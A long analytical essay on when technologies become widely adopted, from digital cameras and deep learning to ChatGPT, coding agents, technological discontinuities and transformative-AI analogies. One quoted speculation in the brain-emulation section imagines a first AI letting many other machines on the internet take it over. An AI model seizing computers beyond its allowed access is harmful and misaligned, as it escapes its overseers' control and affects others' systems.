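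Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%. The best earlier results, from more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%. Four fewer errors could be luck, but an old and simple method had at least matched the most elaborate ones.

That network took 114.5 hours to train. At a fortieth of the speed, it would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors more than a decade earlier were at least another 20 times slower, so training would have taken about ten years. Researchers in the 1990s therefore could not have finished the experiment needed to find out how well large plain networks worked.

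The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of computing power, because the team also stretched and rotated the training pictures on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. But in 2003 other researchers used similar distortions on a network with a single layer of 800 units, and its error was 0.70%. The larger networks that the graphics card made possible probably account for most of the improvement since then.

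Computing power had also made up for the lack of a better training method. Deep networks, those with many layers, were hard to train, so since 2006 some researchers had prepared each layer separately before the main training. Cireşan and colleagues had enough computing power to skip that step.

For photographs, which are much larger than MNIST's 784-pixel pictures, data was probably a limiting component too. A network with AlexNet's 60 million weights could memorise a small set of photographs without learning to recognise new ones. Even with 1.2 million pictures, Krizhevsky and his co-authors had to switch off units at random during training to discourage memorising. In the weakest-link model, the product therefore became possible in 2009, when ImageNet appeared, and AlexNet followed three years later.

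### Ideas that wait for suitable hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, and that better ideas can fail because they don't. Neural networks are her main example. Ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory through a single channel, which made them poorly suited to neural networks, which need huge quantities of numbers. At the time, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which suited both the processors and the available programming languages.

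Some engineers built special chips for neural networks from the late 1980s. Hooker explains that these failed commercially because no consumer market existed to pay for repeated improvements. Gamers later provided one, much as camcorder buyers had paid for better image sensors. She compares two projects to show how much graphics cards reduced the cost. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

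The theory is hard to test because anyone with a failed idea can blame the hardware and, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily find out whether the idea would have succeeded on different machines. The neural network case is convincing mainly because Cireşan and colleagues later ran the old method on new hardware and it worked.

She suspects that unsuitable hardware is holding back other ideas now. One is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects better than the convolutional network does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips AI developers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chip makers now optimise their designs for one type of network, the transformer, which could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, where a program refines a whole passage in several steps.

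### Why ChatGPT came two years after GPT-3

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Earlier language networks read one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. During training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once, which suits graphics processors. For each word, it scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information about those words. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a well-trained network gives "trophy" a large weight when processing "it".

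In 2020 OpenAI used this design for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. It could translate, summarise and answer questions when given a few examples. OpenAI gave selected software developers access that June and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Developers built several hundred applications with it, but most people never heard of it.

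GPT-3 continued text instead of following instructions. When someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. OpenAI addressed this by training on human feedback, in three steps. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

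People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights and this extra training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. As in the MNIST experiment, adding one component to an existing design gave much better results, but here the component was a training method instead of computing power.

However, OpenAI made models with this training the standard choice for developers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and no boom followed. ChatGPT, released on 30 November, mostly added a simple chat window, training on conversations, a somewhat better model and free access. It had a million users after five days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

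A free chat window alone was not enough either. In August 2022 Meta offered Americans a free chatbot called BlenderBot 3, based on a network as large as GPT-3, but its answers were often confused and it never became popular. The comparison is rough because the companies and their training methods differed, but the two cases suggest that ChatGPT needed both good answers and easy access. Human feedback made the answers good enough for ordinary people. The free chat window came last, so it was the limiting component by the definition used here.

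It was also the easiest component to build, and OpenAI could probably have released something similar months earlier. A forecaster who followed only the size of language models would have had no reason to expect a boom in November 2022 in particular. The boom was fast because, as with video calls, people could use the new service on phones and computers they had already bought for other purposes.

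### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again. Programmers built popular versions in spring 2023, including AutoGPT. These often got stuck repeating the same steps, and they were prototypes by the standard of The Roots of Progress.

The limiting component was probably the model's reliability over many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden change to someone who cares only about finished work. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than this calculation implies.

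From late 2024, developers made models more reliable by training them on problems whose answers a computer could check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Programmers, unlike people in most other professions, had for decades written automated tests to catch one another's mistakes and kept records that let them undo any change. These practices made agents more useful for software, because agents could use the tests to check their own work and users could easily discard bad results.

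Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. The company reported that sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. But in an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks and took 19% longer on those they did with AI tools, although they believed they had been faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to do some of the tasks without AI, which made the results hard to interpret.

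That reluctance is evidence of adoption, and AI companies now use coding agents in their own research. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that around 80% of American computer programmers use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses.

### Which measures have tipped

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, has spread at least as fast as earlier information technologies. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared it with the personal computer, using the wording of a 1984 government survey. In 1984, three years after the launch of the IBM PC, 25% of American workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI for theirs. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that internet use was 20% after two years,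 compared with nearly 40% of working-age adults who had used generative AI after the same time. Bick, Blandin and Deming later revised their AI figures upwards.

The comparison depends on the starting dates. Computers took seven years to reach 25% if the count starts in 1977, when Apple began selling a popular home computer. Starting AI's count at GPT-3's release in 2020 instead of ChatGPT's would add about two and a half years, but AI would still be faster. Bick and his co-authors suggest that AI spread faster partly because computers were expensive, while ChatGPT is free to try.

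The table gives later figures from ITHome, the continuing survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*), and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The last column is a judgement about whether each measure has already risen quickly to a high level.

| Measure | August 2024 | Latest | Tipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 200 million | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Yes |
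| US adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 45% | 62% (May 2026) | Yes |
| US workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% (May 2026) | Partly |
| US work hours in which workers use it | 4.1% | 6.3% (May 2026) | No |
| US work hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% (May 2026) | No |

Overall use among American adults rose from almost nothing to 45% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then by only 17 percentage points in the next 21 months. About 29% of the remaining non-users adopted it each year in the first period, and about 19% in the second. In the Bass model, this rate rises as more people adopt, because adopters influence others. The fall in this rate suggests that the keenest people adopted first, or that a substantial minority will never adopt.

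Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* calculates a later and steeper rise, in which weekly use of ChatGPT took nearly two years to reach 10% of the American population and only about six months more to reach 30%. But 28% of the adults Bick and his co-authors surveyed in late 2024 already used ChatGPT, so some of the jump probably came from occasional users who began using it weekly.

Worldwide growth has also slowed. Weekly ChatGPT users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025, then grew by half over the following year. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), the total was approaching a billion about seven months later than OpenAI had projected.

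Use at work has followed a different path. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, published around the start of 2026, argued that business adoption was levelling off. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs had risen by only 4 percentage points in the year to August 2025. But it then rose by almost 8 points in nine months, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

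Revenue appears to be growing faster than any of these measures. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year and cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that companies would need about $650 billion a year to justify their planned spending up to 2030. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI expected to bring in $25 billion in 2026, up from $10 billion in 2025. This projection may be too optimistic, as OpenAI's projection for users was. PYMNTS attributes Anthropic's recent lead over OpenAI in revenue to Anthropic's popularity with businesses.

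### Wide use, shallow use

The growth in hours saved comes almost entirely from new users. Dividing the hours saved by the share of workers who use AI gives an average saving of 4.8% of a user's working time in August 2024 and 4.9% in May 2026, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. The share of working time in which the average user had help from AI rose from about 12% to 14%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. The averages could still have changed little if newer users have less need for AI and bring them down.

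Daily use at work is also low. Mint reports that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* describes a separate survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption above 50%, and none above 70%. Even in occupations where almost everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

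Predictions of what AI could do explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the set of predictions. Medical secretaries' use was 16.8%, compared with a predicted 61%, probably because they handle private records. Electric car sales also differ greatly between countries, despite similar batteries. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks, so people may use it more as they learn, although keen users may also have started earlier.

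Survey estimates of AI adoption by firms vary widely. According to TechInformed's summary of a Federal Reserve note, Census Bureau data put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. Another survey in the note implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Most American firms are small, so a few large adopters can employ most of the workforce. The survey questions also differ, and executives may not know what their staff are using. In another summary of the note, Conor Gowder adds that over 20% of firms in the Census data expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, which would be a modest increase.

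Using AI somewhere in a business is also easier than reorganising around it, as factory owners found with electric motors. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the businesses surveyed had taken part in the bank's training programme, so both figures are probably lower among typical small firms.

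Executives expect little change in AI adoption soon. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only a net 4% of firms expected to move from using no AI to using some within three years. These forecasts could be too low, as the camera industry's short-range forecasts were in the late 1990s, particularly if agents become as reliable in other office work as they have in programming.

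## What the cases share, and how often change is sudden

The table compares the main cases. Where figures exist, the year of mass use is when about half of possible users had the product, or when it accounted for half of the relevant total, such as factory horsepower. The times from 10% to 50% for digital cameras and smartphones assume that adoption followed a logistic curve.

| Case | First working version | Mass use | Limiting component or complement | On a measurable trend? | Years from 10% to 50% | Did anyone forecast the date? |
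|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital camera | 1975 | About 2005 | Cheap memory and home computers; for prints, cheap sensors | Mostly | 4 (US sales), 6 (US households) | Kodak did in 1978; Sasson was 4–8 years early |
| Smartphone | 1994 | About 2013 | Probably mobile data | Yes | 8.5 (US adults) | General Magic was over 10 years early |
| Video call | 1964 | 2010s | Cheap bandwidth, then enough other users | Bandwidth only | Unknown | AT&T was about 30 years early |
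| VR headset | 1980s | Not yet | Disputed | Disputed | Not reached | No date to check yet |
| Electric car | Before 1900 | 2025 in China, not yet worldwide | Cheap batteries, then policy and charging | Batteries only | Not reached worldwide | Several tried, with errors both ways |
| Factory motor | About 1883 | About 1918 | Reorganised factories | No | About 14 | Unknown |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | About 1971 | Control for the first flight; airports and jets for travel | Engines only | Unknown | No |
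| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | Never (about 17% of electricity at its peak) | Discovery of fission | No | Not reached | No |
| Language model | 2020 | About 2025 | Human feedback, then a free chat window | No | About 2 (US adults) | Unknown |

Most of these products took decades to reach mass use. In the five cases where each date is a single year, mass use came 5, 19, 30, 35 and 68 years after the first working version. The 5-year figure is for language models, counted from GPT-3. Counting from LeCun's 1989 network would make it 36 years.

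A long delay before mass use did not make later adoption faster. Digital cameras and factory motors took about equally long to reach mass use, but motors took more than twice as long to go from 10% to 50% adoption.

The cases differ most in whether anyone could have tracked the limiting component. Smartphones and, mostly, digital cameras depended on parts that were improving at a measurable rate. In most of the other cases, the last component to arrive was at least partly something nobody could have tracked, such as a better factory layout or an unknown nuclear reaction. In those cases, trends in the other components give only the earliest possible date, which helps explain why the date AT&T forecast was so early.

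These cases can't show how common sudden change is, because people tend to remember technologies that succeeded or surprised them. Researchers have assembled broader collections of data on technologies' sales, replacement and performance.

### When sales take off

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied 31 categories of household goods that were new to American consumers. Sales typically stayed low for some time and then rose sharply, by more than 400% on average. The managers they spoke to tended to forecast linear growth, and many didn't know that most successful products took off this way.

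Percentage growth alone is a poor test of takeoff, because sales can triple from 1,000 to 3,000 without the product reaching many people. Golder and Tellis therefore used a threshold for percentage growth that is lower for products with higher existing sales. The takeoff is the first year in which growth crosses the threshold. This rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90% of the categories.

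Sixteen product categories introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its starting level and only 1.7% of the market had bought the product. Categories introduced before the war took 18 years.

With the average values given earlier, the Bass model passes 1.7% within about six months of launch, or a year if only half the market will ever buy. Real products took six years to get there. Golder and Tellis point out that researchers often fit such models to data that begin at takeoff, so the average values probably describe growth after takeoff, not the slow years before it.

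Falling prices alone also seem too gradual to explain the takeoff. A fall to 63% of the starting price over six years is about 7% a year. In the lognormal example used earlier, if a product had 1.7% adoption and its price fell at that rate, its yearly sales would grow by about 26%, far less than 400%. Something else must usually contribute, such as imitation, a better product or an unusually large price cut.

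Buyers may also be more alike in the most they will pay than that example assumes. Many of the products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100, which would make sense if many people refuse to pay more than a round number. In Cabral's model, adoption is more likely to jump when buyers are alike. But the sample is small, and a price can easily fall near one of three round numbers by chance.

Golder and Tellis also built a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it hasn't already. Using price, year of introduction and market penetration, the model predicted takeoff with an average error of 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when forecasting one year ahead. These errors are small compared with Kodak's or AT&T's, but the forecasts begin only when a product goes on sale. By then, someone has already judged it ready to sell, and much of the uncertainty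 in cases such as the digital camera came earlier.

They acknowledge that price and sales can affect each other, and that they left out complementary products. The average delay also doesn't cover products that never take off.

Golder and Tellis (2004) later found that sales of new consumer durables typically grew by 45% a year for eight years, a 20-fold increase. Digital camera shipments rose 26-fold in 11 years, so their growth was fairly ordinary.

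### Why some replacements take longer

A new technology also has to displace an old one. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) examined ten attempts to do this between 1972 and 2009 in lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon wafers. The figures below come from their 2011 manuscript.

A lithography machine shines light or another form of energy through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a sensitive chemical, the resist. The energy source and lens are components of the machine. The mask and resist are complements, which the chip maker has to combine with it. For machines with lenses, the smallest feature that the process can print is

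k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and k depends mainly on the mask and resist. A shorter wavelength prints finer circuits, but it may need a new resist that reacts properly to it.

Lithography is a good test because every new generation printed finer features than the old one at launch, and customers knew about it and wanted it. Yet some generations took over within a few years and others never did. Adner and Kapoor explain the difference by whether the new generation needed major improvements in its complements and whether the old one could still improve.

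| New generation needed better complements? | Old generation could improve? | New generations | Time to overtake the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| No | Yes | I-line | 7 years |
| Yes | Yes | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | Over 11 years on average; 157 nm had not succeeded |
| Yes | No | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

The 248-nanometre generation shows how both delays work. It went on sale in 1988, but its resist wasn't ready. Conference papers on the resist peaked in 1994, and sales of the machines took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile the older I-line machines, which used a wavelength of 365 nanometres, kept improving. Moving from 365 to 248 nanometres shrinks the smallest feature by 32% if nothing else changes. A new kind of mask let I-line machines shrink their smallest feature from 500 to 350 nanometres,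 or 30%, nearly matching the gain from the new wavelength. The new generation took 11 years to overtake I-line.

The number of papers about a missing complement could therefore give some warning of a takeoff. But someone watching in 1994 would not have known that the number had peaked, and researchers can also stop writing about a problem because they have given up on it.

Adner and Kapoor expected the combination in the last row to produce a long delay followed by very fast replacement. That did not happen with electron beams or X-rays, because the G-line generation arrived before anyone had solved the problems with either technology, and it quickly replaced the old machines. Adner and Kapoor treat this as partial support for their prediction, since the old technology did prove fragile. The case also shows that forecasters may correctly see that an old technology is about to be replaced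 but choose the wrong successor.

The evidence comes from one industry, and one row of the table has only one case. The measure of improvement is also partly circular. Adner and Kapoor counted how much the old machines improved after the new ones appeared, but manufacturers have more time and reason to improve the old ones when the new ones are delayed. Some of the improvement may be a result of slow replacement rather than its cause. Adner and Kapoor reply that the experts they interviewed agreed on which technologies had reached their limits.

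The framework still helps explain some of the other cases. Film was a mature product and its competitor lacked complements, which under the framework should lead to a long delay and then a fast collapse. Electric cars needed chargers while petrol cars kept improving, so replacement should be slower. Group drive similarly prolonged the use of shafts and belts in factories. But a case is easy to fit to one of four categories when the outcome is known.

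### Jumps in performance

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for discontinuities in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the performance of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress:

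size of jump = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, that increase would have taken over 130 years instead of two.

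The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and classed jumps of at least a hundred years as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly did not belong to it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 of 38 |
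| Separate events behind all the jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a large, robust jump | 10 |
| Average share of a trend's progress that came from large, robust jumps | 14% |

The 12 trends make up 32% of the total, but this is not a base rate for technology in general. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe the figure as a loose upper bound. The ten events also overlap in subject. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that four of them concern the speed of sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic.

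The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if British warships are assumed to have grown steadily in size. But their growth had been accelerating, and measured against that accelerating trend, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

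The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can choose the measure and the period to suit their story. The objection applies whether they are arguing for a jump or against one. AlexNet, which many researchers remember as a turning point, fell short of a ten-year jump.

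Some jumps in one measure come from smooth progress in another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until they could fly about 2,600 km without landing. The extra speed was an overhang that pilots could use as soon as they had the range. Grace estimates that the 1903 Wright aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have flown that far.

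Jumps of this kind are partly predictable. A missile has to travel at thousands of kilometres an hour to coast across an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would break the speed record by a wide margin. The first one did so in 1957, and it cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

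Grace also found that jumps were more common in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. An inventor can maximise one feature by giving up others, as the Germans did with a First World War gun that could shell Paris from 120 km away but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

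Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year for a while afterward. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is correct, a jump is a reason to expect more rapid progress to follow.

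### A less selective list

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies whose editors were not looking for jumps. He thought 19 of the 50 technologies he considered had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the possible discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

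In the data file *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) rates photography "Probably not" as a discontinuity. The entry covers the whole history of photography since the eighteenth century, and his comments don't mention digital cameras, so the rating is weak evidence about them. He rates aviation and nuclear technology as big discontinuities and batteries as a possible small one. He also rates cars as a big discontinuity, but because of Ford's production methods rather than the car itself.

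Sempere's ratings are subjective judgements, mostly based on each technology's Wikipedia article, and he suspects that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. He guessed that a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 in 50 overall (roughly 10%). A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey checked the eight technologies that Sempere and AI Impacts had both examined and found that three had passed. That is close to Sempere's guess, although eight cases is a small sample.

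So the share of technologies that ever have a large, clear jump is probably closer to a tenth than a third. The chance of a jump in any given year is much lower, and Sempere estimates it at about 1% for a technology that will have one at some point.

### Fast adoption with smooth progress

Takeoffs in sales are common among successful products, while large jumps in performance appear uncommon. Both findings can be true because steady improvement can produce a burst of buying, as in the falling-price example above.

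Smooth progress could have been enough to make digital cameras take over as quickly as they did. By Sasson's account, the number of pixels in affordable cameras doubled about every three years. Suppose that two-thirds of buyers had requirements within a factor of four, for example between 1 and 4 million pixels. Digital cameras would then have gone from 10% to 90% of sales in about 7.8 years without any jump in quality. The estimate from actual American sales was 7.6 years. The close match is partly luck, because nobody measured how buyers' requirements varied, and price mattered too.

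A jump in performance can also happen without adoption. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps in the survey. It worked for about a month, and the next successful cable came eight years later.

One commenter on Sempere's post argued that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress is nearly useless for judging risk, because a historian with enough data can make almost anything look smooth. The commenter suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. Smooth progress can still be sudden in this sense, because it gives useful warning only to people who know which measure to watch. The collapse of film was sudden for manufacturers who watched only their own sales,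 although they could have seen it coming years earlier from sensor quality and camera prices.

### Models of invention by combination

In most of the cases, inventors combined parts that already existed. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak studied this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004; published in a journal in 2006). The technologies in their model are logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. A computer can check exactly what each circuit does, which would be impossible for a random combination of real machines.

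Arthur (2016) describes how the program starts with a few simple elements and combines them, possibly at random. If a combination is useful, the program keeps it as a building block for later combinations. A circuit counts as useful if it meets a need on a list that Arthur and Polak wrote in advance.

After about 250,000 steps, the program had produced a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are 2^589,824 possible functions with 16 input bits and 9 output bits, far too many for random search to find this one directly. The program succeeded because simpler circuits had met simpler needs along the way. When Arthur and Polak removed those simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear.

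Arthur and Polak give radio as a real example. In 1912, engineers used the triode, an early vacuum tube, to build an amplifier, which made possible other circuits that radio transmission needed. Camcorders met a simpler need of this kind during the development that led to the digital camera, as video games did during the development that led to AlexNet.

The simulation shows that intermediate uses can be essential, at least for logic circuits. It can't show how long development takes, because its steps don't correspond to years and nobody in it has to pay for parts. Arthur and Polak also chose the list of needs, whereas real inventors often don't know which intermediate products people will want.

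If inventions are the raw material for further inventions, their number might grow faster and faster. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out when this leads to runaway growth. If N is the number of inventions and any two can combine, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so

dN/dt = μN²,

where μ is the rate at which pairs produce something new. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, so N becomes infinite after 40 years.

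This result changes if old inventions fall out of use. Suppose each new invention combines k earlier ones, and the chance of using an earlier invention falls with the number made since, raised to the power γ. Growth then runs away only if

k(1 − γ) > 1.

When each invention combines two earlier ones, runaway growth occurs only if γ is below 0.5. If the chance of reuse falls exponentially instead, there is no runaway growth for any k. The number of inventions recent enough to be useful eventually stops growing, so inventors produce new ones at a constant rate.

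Solé and his co-authors fitted the simple runaway model to recent American patent data ending in 2010 and got infinite growth in 2027. They did not treat this as a firm prediction and warned that it is hard to decide which years to include. The rate of patenting had followed different patterns in different periods, and between the industrial revolution and the 1990s the number of patents grew more slowly than exponentially.

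Later patents do not fit the curve. The US Patent Office issued patent number 12 million in June 2024, about one and a half times the number it had reached by the end of 2010. The fitted curve predicts almost a fivefold increase over that period. Patent counts are also a poor measure of progress, because the transistor counts the same as a small improvement to a bottle cap.

Models of this kind can show which assumptions lead to runaway growth. Whether growth runs away depends heavily on how quickly old inventions become useless, which nobody has measured well. The models also leave out the cost of testing combinations and treat all inventions as interchangeable. Even a model that correctly predicted the total number of inventions in 1975 could not have predicted when Sasson's camera would sell.

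## What the analogies can and cannot say about transformative AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The history of the digital camera suggests an argument that it could arrive suddenly:

1. Transformative AI needs several components, such as computing power, learning methods, reliability over long tasks and perhaps robots.
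2. Most of these are improving, and some are already better than they need to be.
3. Until the last one is good enough, the effect on the economy will stay small.
4. Once the last one is ready, people can use the surplus in all the others at once, so the effect will be large and sudden.

Premise 3 is the weakest-link model, and premise 4 adds an overhang. The argument does not imply a date, so someone who accepts all of it could expect transformative AI in 2030 or in 2090.

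The published arguments discussed here use examples other than the digital camera. One of the closest is Steve Newman's essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, which argues that dramatic changes often happen when something crosses a threshold. For example, if each person with a virus infects 0.9 others, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases on average. If each infects 1.1 others, the 50th round of infections averages 117 new cases.

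Newman's threshold for AI is adaptability. In the past, when a machine took over one job, people moved to another that no machine could do. If AI could learn new jobs faster than people, they would have no jobs left to move to. He thinks the largest changes would also require capable robots and better materials and manufacturing, but he expects advanced AI to speed up work on both. He doubts that AI will transform the world in the next few years but sees a strong case that it will within 50.

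One reader objected that AI is not becoming more adaptable. The reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents, but GPT-4o produced gibberish. Gemini 3, a later model, transcribed them well enough to be useful. The father had to wait for a better model rather than teach the old one a new skill, much as camera buyers had to wait for better sensors.

### Why the order of the components matters

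The most exact version of the argument concerns brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three requirements: scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a working model of its neurons, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. Researchers would need to know how each part of the brain behaves, but not how the parts together produce thought. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) lists much the same requirements.

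Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Most experts at a 2007 workshop thought that one of the levels in this table would be enough. The dates are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of when $1 million would buy the necessary processing power.

| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Date if prices follow supercomputers | Date if prices follow ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send simple pulses | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
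| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Electrical activity and basic chemistry | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

With a budget of $1 billion, the first row's dates become about 2008 and 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, passed 10^18 calculations a second in 2022. The 2023 estimate, based on ordinary computers, was close, while the 2008 estimate, based on supercomputers, was about 14 years early.

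Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what happens if computing power isn't the last component to arrive. They started from an older argument that computers would soon outperform the brain cheaply, that suitable software would probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, notes that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not improved nearly as much.

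If computing power comes last, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, and further growth will depend on better hardware. If software comes last, computers will have kept improving while researchers were stuck on the software, so the developers can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost immediately. AI Impacts calls this spare computing power a "hardware overhang" (*Hardware overhang*, 2018). *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a speaker who expected the first AI to have a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, and many other machines on the internet to take over.

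For example, suppose that one emulation initially needs a $1 billion computer, and that the price of computing halves every two years.

| Years after a $1 billion computer becomes powerful enough | Cost of a computer for one emulation | Emulations that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 10 | $31 million | 32 |
| 20 | $1 million | About 1,000 |
| 30 | $31,000 | About 33,000 |

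If computing comes last, society experiences the stages in the table one at a time and has two decades before an emulation's computer costs $1 million. If the neuron models come 20 years later than the computing, the first successful project can buy computers for about 1,000 emulations at once. In this example, the delay makes the consequences of success more sudden without making success more likely.

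The order also affects how much warning people get. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human brain. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, computers powerful enough to emulate a mouse brain would arrive 11 to 19 years before those needed for a human brain. If scanning and neuron models were already good enough, a working mouse emulation would show people that human emulation was coming. If the neuron models came last, the field might seem to make no progress for decades and then succeed.

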